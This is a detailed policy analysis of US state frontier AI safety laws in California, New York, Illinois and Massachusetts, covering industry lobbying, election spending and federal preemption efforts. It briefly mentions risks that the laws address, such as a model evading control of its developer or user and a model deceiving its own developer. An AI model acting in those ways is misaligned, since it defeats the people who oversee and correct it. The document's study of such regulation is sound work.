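*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) sets out Andreessen Horowitz's broader case against state rules on AI development. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under its main test, a court weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits and strikes the law down if the burden is clearly excessive.

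In the most important recent case, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs that farmers had confined cruelly. The Court stressed that farmers could choose to change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer does not have those choices. Suppose a startup in Seattle releases an open model, which anyone can download, and another company offers it to customers in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, covered models deployed in the state, so the startup might be liable even if its terms of use forbade offering the model there.

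The argument is much weaker for large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can spread the cost of an audit across customers nationwide, and in the pork case the Court held that compliance costs were not enough to make a law unconstitutional. The startups that the firm calls "Little Tech" mostly fall below the thresholds in frontier AI laws. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study in which small companies' profits fell 12 percent after Europe adopted its privacy law, compared with less than 5 percent at large ones, but that law, unlike the frontier AI laws, applies to businesses of almost every size. Their point about open models still has some force when a very large company releases one, because the company can't control where people use it.

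Like ALEC, the firm wants states to police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave it to Congress to regulate model development. A state frontier AI law regulates model development, so changing its thresholds would not fully resolve the firm's objection.

### Election spending

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. According to Politico, by May 2026 it had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who was running for Congress after sponsoring the RAISE Act. The act was already law, but the spending could keep Bores out of Congress and discourage legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills.

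Other super PACs, with money from Meta and Google, had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. That is an average of over $1 million per race, compared with the $10,000 that Encode gave to Doug Fiefia's campaign in Utah. Both companies have many other interests in California, so it is hard to tell from the total how much AI policy affected their choice of candidates.

Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced its support for SB 315 only after the bill had passed. Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher who saw this as "a possible sign of improvement." That may be right, but the support came too late to help the sponsors find votes. The support also put two groups backed by Andreessen Horowitz on opposite sides of the bill, since the American Innovators Network had opposed it.

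OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it supported, but its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund the campaign against the law's sponsor. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way." A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a frontier AI bill would have to consider both the endorsement and the campaign money.

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI rules and opposes federal efforts to limit state laws. The group supports Senator Marsha Blackburn, who opposed the federal moratorium in 2025 and then ran for governor of Tennessee. Legislators who work on frontier AI therefore hear from well-funded groups on both sides.

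### Commercial motives

OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in matching laws. Politico describes the laws OpenAI favors as a stable framework with few "regulatory teeth" and little new liability. Any company that sells one product in every state would want the same, and it would save Anthropic money too.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company or industry, often at the expense of its competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has complained of inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions and written that it will not take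 some risks "even if they would make money."

The rules that Anthropic supports apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching that. WIRED was less sure, because Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars and could reach that threshold before long.

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a year of independent evaluations cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer right at the threshold, but about 0.01 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. The rules could therefore give Anthropic some advantage over a rising competitor, though $5 million is small compared with the billions it takes to develop a frontier model.

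Capture does not explain everything Anthropic has done. A company that mainly wanted to keep out startups would have little reason to support a threshold that exempts nearly all of them. Anthropic also lobbied against SB 3444, which would presumably have protected both it and OpenAI from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so favorable public reports from outside evaluators could help it persuade customers.

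Some critics think open models are the real target. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models' abilities through systematic prompting. Some AI researchers suspect that Anthropic wants the federal government to ban Chinese open models that compete with its products. Fernandez said Anthropic had not singled out open models in any state bill it had endorsed.

Neither company has run a comparable state campaign on jobs or data centers, which WIRED notes are among the AI issues voters raise more often. That could mean that both take catastrophic risk seriously, or that rules on it cost them less than rules on employment or electricity would.

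AI safety advocates have often sided with Anthropic in the states, but they have found that they can't take its drafts on trust either. In October 2026, an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked, and some advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

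## How frontier provisions changed from state to state

The three frontier AI laws that states have passed share most of their sentences, despite the lobbying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use one core template, after California and New York. A Massachusetts committee has approved a bill that follows the same template. The texts differ in a few clauses, which largely determine how much outsiders can find out about a company's models.

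| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final text | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts S. 2630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published, from 2028 | Published |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same as New York | Same as California |
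| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | No, but the Senate's 2026 language adds a yearly one |
| Independent risk evaluation | No | No | No | No, but the Senate's 2026 language adds one at least every 120 days |
| Release limits | None | None | None | None |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Same as California |
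| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can fine developers for missing filings | Attorney general; a state agency can fine developers for missing filings | Attorney general |

The computing threshold is weak evidence that one state copied another. As CSIS points out, it originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also influenced the European Union's AI Act. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in May 2026, using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The true number is probably higher, since outsiders can estimate the computing power behind only some models.

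Developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. But the main fines in the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use them against a smaller developer that broke the law by hiding an incident. The gap in all three texts presumably came from California's.

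### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 regulated more of the industry than any later state bill. According to CSIS, it placed duties on developers, companies that operate large computing clusters, and auditors. Developers and cluster operators would have had to identify their customers, and developers would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with some fine-tuned versions. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

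When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency and proposed whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of models.

SB 53 kept the first two ideas. In July 2025 California's legislators added a duty to hire a third party, but they removed it before the final vote. The law requires large developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

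SB 53 does little to meet Newsom's stated objection. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so its main duties fall on fewer companies than SB 1047's would have. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create catastrophic risks, but legislators dropped that requirement. The veto message was therefore a poor guide to what Newsom would sign. The removal of shutdown and liability rules better explains why he signed SB 53.

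Legislators strengthened SB 53's definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from 100 casualties in earlier versions to 50 in the final text. They also added loss of control, in which a model evades its developer or user, to the risks that companies must consider. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts copied both changes.

### New York before and after the governor's deal

New York's legislature passed a much stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the act covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output. CSIS suspects that legislators had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes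 Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, the act barred developers from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

Governor Hochul signed the original text of New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after industry pressure led to a deal on a milder replacement, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators introduced the replacement, a chapter amendment, on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

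The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that the legislature had passed and replaces it with one that keeps almost none of the earlier wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk come directly from California's law.

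The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the replacement on March 27. New York's release limit therefore seems to have been in force for about a week, though everyone involved knew it would be replaced. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's RAISE Act lost its release limit, its yearly audit and its coverage of distilled models. It also lost a requirement, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that developers make unredacted safety plans available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The bill's first version protected whistleblowers, but the enacted law does not. CSIS calls this omission a missed opportunity because such protection is cheap and effective. Employees may still have some protection under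 New York's general labor law.

The change in coverage matters most for well-funded startups. A company that has spent $300 million on computing but earned only $100 million last year would have had every duty in the act under the June text. The final text doesn't require that company to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is too low.

New York kept or added several requirements that go beyond California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York's attorney general would therefore have a better case against a vague document. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay for the office's work.

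That office could be the most important part of the deal because it can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without returning to the legislature. It might, for instance, require companies to send it their safety frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. Neither SB 315 nor S. 2630 gives its state agency such broad power.

The final law also adds requirements, including that developers publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. Cooley finds no counterpart to this in the June text. The deal preserved several important provisions from the legislature's version, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says, but it dropped those that could have stopped a release or brought in an outside auditor.

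### Does New York still require an audit?

Published accounts differ on whether New York's law requires a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's December 2025 summary lists the audit as a requirement, with a report that developers must publish and send to the state. Cooley wrote three months later that the state had dropped the audit requirement.

The statute shows that Cooley is right. None of the new article's ten sections requires an audit. The list of violations includes failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow one's own framework, but not failing to hire an auditor. The article mentions third parties in only two places. A framework must describe how the developer uses them to assess risks, and the report on each new model must summarize how far they were involved.

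The new office probably could not restore the audit requirement by rule, because its express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication. A court might well find that a duty to hire an auditor goes beyond those.

Davis Wright Tremaine's December description was accurate for the text Hochul had just signed, which included an audit requirement. The firm's later guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), covers the amended law. The version with the audit requirement is still easy to find, so anyone who wants to copy New York's law should check which version they have.

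### Michigan and the first Massachusetts bills

Michigan's HB 4668 belongs to a different group of bills. CSIS reports that it applies to developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million across their models in the past year. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, used the same $100 million test. Both bills may have been attempts to reach companies like DeepSeek, whose final training run was reportedly cheap but came after hundreds of experiments.

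The Michigan bill requires an outside audit and protects whistleblowers, but it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It reaches level 4 of the strength scale without meeting all of level 3. In mid-2026, CSIS judged that the bill was not close to passing and that legislators might still remove or soften the audit requirement.

Massachusetts began with a copy of SB 1047. Senator Barry Finegold's S. 37, filed in January 2025, included shutdown duties, a ban on dangerous releases and identity checks for computing customers. Even its definition of a computing cluster, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025), sets a minimum network speed and computing capacity, details that matter only for regulating the companies that run the clusters.

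That October, the month after Newsom signed SB 53, a committee replaced Finegold's text with S. 2630. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) follows SB 53 so closely that it keeps some of California's drafting conventions. It calls its lettered parts "subdivisions", as California does, whereas the Massachusetts Senate's later text calls them "subsections". The lettering also restarts at (a) halfway through Section 2, where California's law begins a new section, apparently because someone left out the heading. The bill also includes a public computing project called MassCompute, the counterpart of California's CalCompute.

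Some of the bill's text came from within the state. The bill sets up an AI innovation fund and limits its payments to a revenue estimate certified by "the secretary of elder affairs". Somebody very likely pasted that sentence from the rules for a fund for older people.

Massachusetts legislators copied California's strict bill and then the milder one that replaced it. This switch took the state from level 6 to level 3 without a veto or a floor vote. A sponsor can more easily defend a text that a governor has signed than one that a governor has vetoed.

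### Illinois combines both laws and adds an audit

Illinois' SB 315 started in January 2025 as an unrelated bill. The Senate replaced its entire text with frontier AI rules through a floor amendment and passed the bill on May 21, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Senate vote was 52 to 5, and the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on May 27 (Governing, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

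The drafters took text from both earlier laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists California's ten framework topics in the same order. It also has whistleblower protection like California's, which New York left out. The 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for later violations and the disclosure statement follow New York, though Illinois makes developers renew the statement every year instead of every two years. The final text sets the deadline at 72 hours, but CSIS gives it as 15 days, perhaps from an earlier draft.

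A shared mistake confirms that the disclosure section came from New York. Both laws penalize operating a "large frontier model" without filing, but neither defines that term. Everywhere else, they use "large" to describe the developer.

Illinois chose the stricter of two available versions on several points, though not on all of them. Its act requires developers to describe how they approach each topic, without New York's requirement to do so "in detail", and its safety framework duty does not start until 2028. That delay matters little while California requires a framework from the same companies, but it would matter if California's law were no longer in force.

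Illinois added smaller provisions that require developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form and bar cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The audit was the main addition and drew most of the criticism. Before the Senate vote, the Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. An amendment then set out who could conduct the audit and what they had to examine. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the amendment drew on requests or recommendations from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project. It also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. A representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected to the lack of national standards.

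Under the final text, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

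The developer sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and the clause that gives them access on request also allows redactions. Another section, however, exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, perhaps because an earlier draft let officials see the whole report. The attorney general might have to start an investigation to read the redacted parts, which are the most likely to matter.

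Illinois enacted an independent audit requirement that New York and California had both dropped from their bills. It probably took the clause from New York. Cooley describes New York's version as a duty to retain a third party each year for an independent compliance audit, and the Illinois text uses almost the same phrase. Both versions required the developer to keep the audit report for five years beyond the life of the model, publish it with redactions and send it to the state's homeland security officials. California's clause is another possible source.

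WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes an advocate who said the changes to the Illinois bill violated the original principle of "three states all following the same framework". But Illinois' audit requirement doesn't conflict with California's or New York's law, so a developer can use one framework, one incident procedure and one audit to comply with all three.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state act if the state's emergency agency designates the federal law as equivalent and that law requires comparable audits. New York has a similar option only for incident reports, and it doesn't require the federal law to include audits.

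### The Massachusetts Senate adds risk evaluations

The audit clause soon appeared in Massachusetts too, where Senator Rush offered an amendment to an economic development bill on July 23, 2026, 17 days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) repeats Illinois' rules on auditors' competence, access and reports nearly word for word. Its audits would start in January 2027, a year earlier than those in Illinois.

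The amendment also goes well beyond Illinois's requirements. Every 180 days, a large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, including any model it uses only internally that is materially more capable than those it has released. The report would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

An outside evaluator would check that conclusion. The developer would hire one within 30 days of each report, and at least every 120 days. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and could question its staff. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. It would have to state whether it disagreed with the developer, then publish its own report.

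This is the clearest example so far of the difference between levels 4 and 5. A company's safety framework might promise only a brief test of whether its model helps with biological weapons. If the company runs the test, an Illinois auditor can report that it complied, while a Massachusetts evaluator could conclude that the test was too weak and that the model was dangerous. But the amendment has no release limit, so the company could still sell the model if it was willing to do so after a critical public report.

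How much the evaluations would reveal depends on how good the tests are. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Senate's text addresses this only indirectly, by directing the attorney general to set qualifications for evaluators, consider licensing them and look for ways to fund new ones.

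Evaluators must also be financially independent of the developer, which is difficult because the developer pays them unless the state arranges other funding. A small firm whose main client is a large AI company might not qualify, and few firms can currently do this work.

The drafting also shows signs of haste. The risk report requirement is in a new subsection numbered "(c 1/2)", but the sentence that sets the first deadline refers to subsection (c), which is about something else. The schedules don't match either. Reports are due every 180 days and evaluations every 120, so an evaluator might review a report that is several months old and already examined by another evaluator.

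The Senate passed the package just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had approved its own version 148 to 2 without frontier rules, although a member had offered similar text as an amendment. Because the House vote was on $561 million of economic development spending, it doesn't show what representatives think about AI.

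Six negotiators, including Finegold, have had the two versions since July 30. Mendelsohn reports that in early December the House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. If the negotiators do not agree by January 5, the bill dies and its sponsors must start again in the new session.

### California's newest bills

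California's legislators have returned to some of the ideas in SB 1047. On December 7, 2026, state senators introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, strengthen human oversight, and create safety standards, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium goes further than anything in SB 1047 and would be at level 6.

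*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill is at level 4 of the scale, with Illinois, if the auditors check compliance, and at level 5 if they test the models, as the governor's November recommendations propose.

In September, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with AI verifiers and auditors, but neither law requires frontier developers to hire one. The Assure Act could add that requirement.

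### Did the heaviest bills fail?

CSIS concluded, from evidence through June 2026, that the heaviest state proposals had failed to gain traction while moderate ones that mirror industry practice became law. In roughly chronological order, these are the highest levels that the bills reached:

| Version | Highest level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 6 | Passed both chambers; governor vetoed it |
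| Massachusetts S. 37 (January 2025) | 6 | Committee replaced it with S. 2630 |
| New York RAISE Act (June 2025) | 6 | Passed both chambers; governor had it rewritten |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 4 | Had not passed by mid-2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 3 | Law |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 (October 2025) | 3 | Senate later used stronger language |
| New York RAISE Act (March 2026) | 3, without whistleblower protection | Law |
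| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 4 | Law |
| Massachusetts Senate language (July 2026) | 5 | In negotiation |
| California moratorium and shutdown package (December 2026) | 6 | Introduced |

The table supports CSIS on what became law, but its phrase "failed to gain traction" is misleading. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act each passed both chambers of their state legislatures. They failed because the governors, both in states with large AI industries, would not accept them. A bill with heavy requirements might do better in a state whose governor has less reason to worry about driving developers away.

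Illinois is harder to reconcile with CSIS's finding. In 2025, the audit requirement was among the heavy provisions. California's legislators had removed it, New York's governor had negotiated it out, and CSIS writes that there was no clear agreement on such duties. A year later, a bill requiring an audit passed the Illinois House with no votes against it. Calling that bill moderate because it passed would make the finding true by definition.

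The better explanation is that Illinois changed only one thing, the audit requirement. Its legislators did not have to argue about what a frontier model was or which risks counted, because two states had already settled those questions and the companies were preparing to comply. Curran's complaint was about who would carry out the audits. It also helped that the two leading developers had endorsed the bill and that the audits were more than a year away.

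Events may have mattered as much as drafting. CSIS notes that federal officials became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Illinois voted the next month. Three laws and one veto are too few to separate the effect of a familiar text from the effect of a more worried legislature.

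CSIS also found that the shutdown requirement had lost support, since none of the newer bills in its comparison included one. But six months later, California's senators introduced the December package, which included emergency shutdown plans.

Two later reports treat California's approach as a sound beginning. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, John Bailey argues that required transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) go further and describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to manage risks and giving public bodies the means to check their claims. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its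 advisers has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Officials receive incident reports and can hear from whistleblowers, but otherwise they mostly have the company's own account of its work. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and say that SB 53 should not be the final step. By their standard, Illinois' audit fills part of a gap in the text the state copied, and the Massachusetts evaluations would fill more of it.

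Massachusetts will be a better test of CSIS's finding than Illinois was. Its Senate added two duties at once, an audit and risk evaluations, and one of the leading developers opposes the evaluations. The negotiators could keep the audit and drop the evaluations, which would make Massachusetts the second state at level 4. If they keep both, Massachusetts will have passed a law based on California's text that is more demanding than any frontier law now in force.

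## How federal pressure affects state frontier bills

Congress could preempt any of these state laws. President Trump has asked it to, and meanwhile his administration has tried to discourage states from legislating. That pressure very probably stopped Utah's bill, but not Illinois's. The main House bill of 2026 would turn much of the states' text into federal law and bar states from adding to it.

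### The administration's tools

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. According to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The order also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with AI laws.

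An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute. According to Levy, the White House had given no indication by mid-June 2026 that it had sued a state or withheld money from one over an AI law.

The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) named New York and California as likely targets. Governor Hochul still signed the final RAISE Act later that month, and California still enacted its laws on AI verifiers and auditors in September.

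States' AI lawmaking also showed no clear relationship to the broadband money at risk. Brennen compared states' shares of the main federal broadband program and found that, as of July 1, states that had enacted AI laws in 2026 had an average of $742 million at stake, compared with $921 million for those that had not. That gap depends on California, which had not yet finished its session. Counting California among the states with new laws reverses the result, with averages of $874 million for that group and $780 million for the rest. Republican-run states were also nearly as likely as Democratic-run ones to have passed an AI law, at 61 and 69 percent.

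In March 2026 the White House published the National Policy Framework, its recommendations to Congress. Biometric Update reports that the framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state powers. The recommendations had no legal force, but three months later two House members produced a draft bill. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented the draft as a response to the White House's call.

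The administration objects more to state regulation than to oversight of frontier models. In early June, Trump signed another order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and Brennen notes that the administration had recently restricted or delayed some releases on national security grounds.

### How Utah's bill failed

Doug Fiefia's HB 286, one of the bills Encode and the Secure AI Project had promoted, met the most direct federal opposition. The White House sent Utah lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It also called the bill "unfixable", according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. HB 286 stalled, and the session closed on March 6.

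The White House called the bill unfixable, so Fiefia could not have met its objection with amendments such as dropping a fine or narrowing a definition. Utah's session lasts less than seven weeks, so legislators who didn't want to defy the president could let the bill run out of time without voting against it.

Other AI bills also failed in Utah that session. A bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, even though the executive order exempted child safety. The White House was therefore not the only obstacle, but KSL and Levy both connect HB 286's failure to it, and neither describes a company campaign against the bill. The short calendar probably made the memo more effective, but there is little reason to think the calendar alone would have killed the bill.

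Fiefia told KSL that the bill was "meant to start an important conversation" and that he would work with industry to refine it before the next session. He was blunter with Bloomberg Government, telling it that "silencing states is not the answer." He said he supported a federal standard but had to protect his constituents, and that he might return with a stronger bill. KSL thought a narrower bill was more likely.

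Florida's House refused to advance chatbot legislation even without a memo about a particular bill. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted new rules on chatbots, including parental controls. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a federal job.

Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that many legislators believe in these bills, but that people at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, get intimidated. Carson is a former Democratic congressman whose group opposes preemption, so he has a motive to describe the resistance this way. Still, his account fits Florida well, and it helps explain how the White House, which has no power over state laws, can stop a bill by influencing one or two people.

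### Nebraska and Tennessee

A Nebraska committee removed the frontier provisions from LB 1083 before time ran out, so they did not fail for lack of time. The state did enact chatbot restrictions in 2026, according to Levy.

No public evidence shows that the White House intervened in Nebraska as it did in Utah. The executive order may have had an indirect effect, because its exception for child safety made a chatbot bill look safer than a frontier bill. Brennen sees a similar shift nationally. Eight Republican-run states and six Democratic-run states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. He adds that the subject would probably have attracted attention anyway.

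In Nebraska, the committee's preference for the popular half of the bill explains the result better than federal pressure or industry lobbying. Lobbying is a weaker explanation because the replacement text was stricter on chatbot companies than the original bill.

Tennessee's HB 1898 emerged from its White House review in a narrower form and passed the House unanimously in mid-April, but it did not become law. The most plausible cause is lack of time, since Tennessee's sessions usually end in late April. Trade groups also opposed the bill, which was easier to block in a hurried Senate than in the House. White House pressure had already affected the bill's content, even if it did not decide the outcome.

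### Why Illinois Republicans could vote yes

Illinois passed its frontier AI law with votes from both parties. When asked about Trump's threat, the law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in Illinois, which mattered more than any greater independence among its Republican legislators. Tennessee's unanimous House vote suggests that Republicans elsewhere were nearly as independent. In Illinois, the White House had no friendly speaker or governor to call, and Republicans could not have stopped the bill on their own. By supporting it, they could help shape it, as they did when they asked for clearer rules on who could be an auditor.

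The Illinois vote also came almost three months after Utah's session ended. By then, federal officials were more worried about frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois bill.

Republican-run states, including Texas, will have another chance to pass frontier bills in 2027. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored Texas's 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that he was not very worried about federal scrutiny because the law fit the White House's intent. He preferred to ban things that people definitely do not want AI to do, rather than regulate what it "could theoretically do". A frontier bill would be harder to defend on that basis, because it is mostly about disasters that have not happened yet.

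### State text returns to Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

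Much of the draft came from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it closely tracked the California, New York and Illinois laws, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the draft went further than any of them by requiring developers to hire federally licensed verifiers to judge whether the developers' efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate, which is level 5 of the strength scale.

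*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the three state laws and "preempt" other California laws, such as one on summaries of training data. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, but state legislatures could not add to them.

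Carson said the draft would turn the existing floor for AI rules into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes objections from Trahan's constituents. Gizmodo reports a survey by the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the draft, in which 63 percent of respondents in her district and 56 percent in Obernolte's opposed weakening their states' AI laws. The survey's phrase "efforts to weaken" probably raised those numbers.

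The sponsors rewrote the proposal and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

| Provision | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compliance audit | Yearly in Illinois | Every six months | Yearly |
| Independent risk evaluation | None | Every six months | At least every six months, for the very largest developers |
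| Registration with government | New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
| Limits on states | None | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Bar on new duties in three areas, with no end date |

The rewrite moved closer to the newest state laws on several points. It adopted the deadline for incident reports used in New York and Illinois and added a registration requirement like theirs, with annual renewal as in Illinois. Unlike the June draft, it also counts a model's deception of its own developer as a safety incident in some cases, as the state laws do.

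A drafting error in the bill may also come from a state law with lettered definitions, such as California's. In the version released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing specifications in "subsection (l)", but the bill's definitions are numbered, so that section has no such subsection.

The FRONTIER Act changes which developers are covered, and by more than the state laws' common template would suggest. A company with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years counts as a large developer if it also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that period. A startup that had earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, while state laws would exempt it from both duties. The Act would require independent risk evaluations only for developers with more than $5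 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

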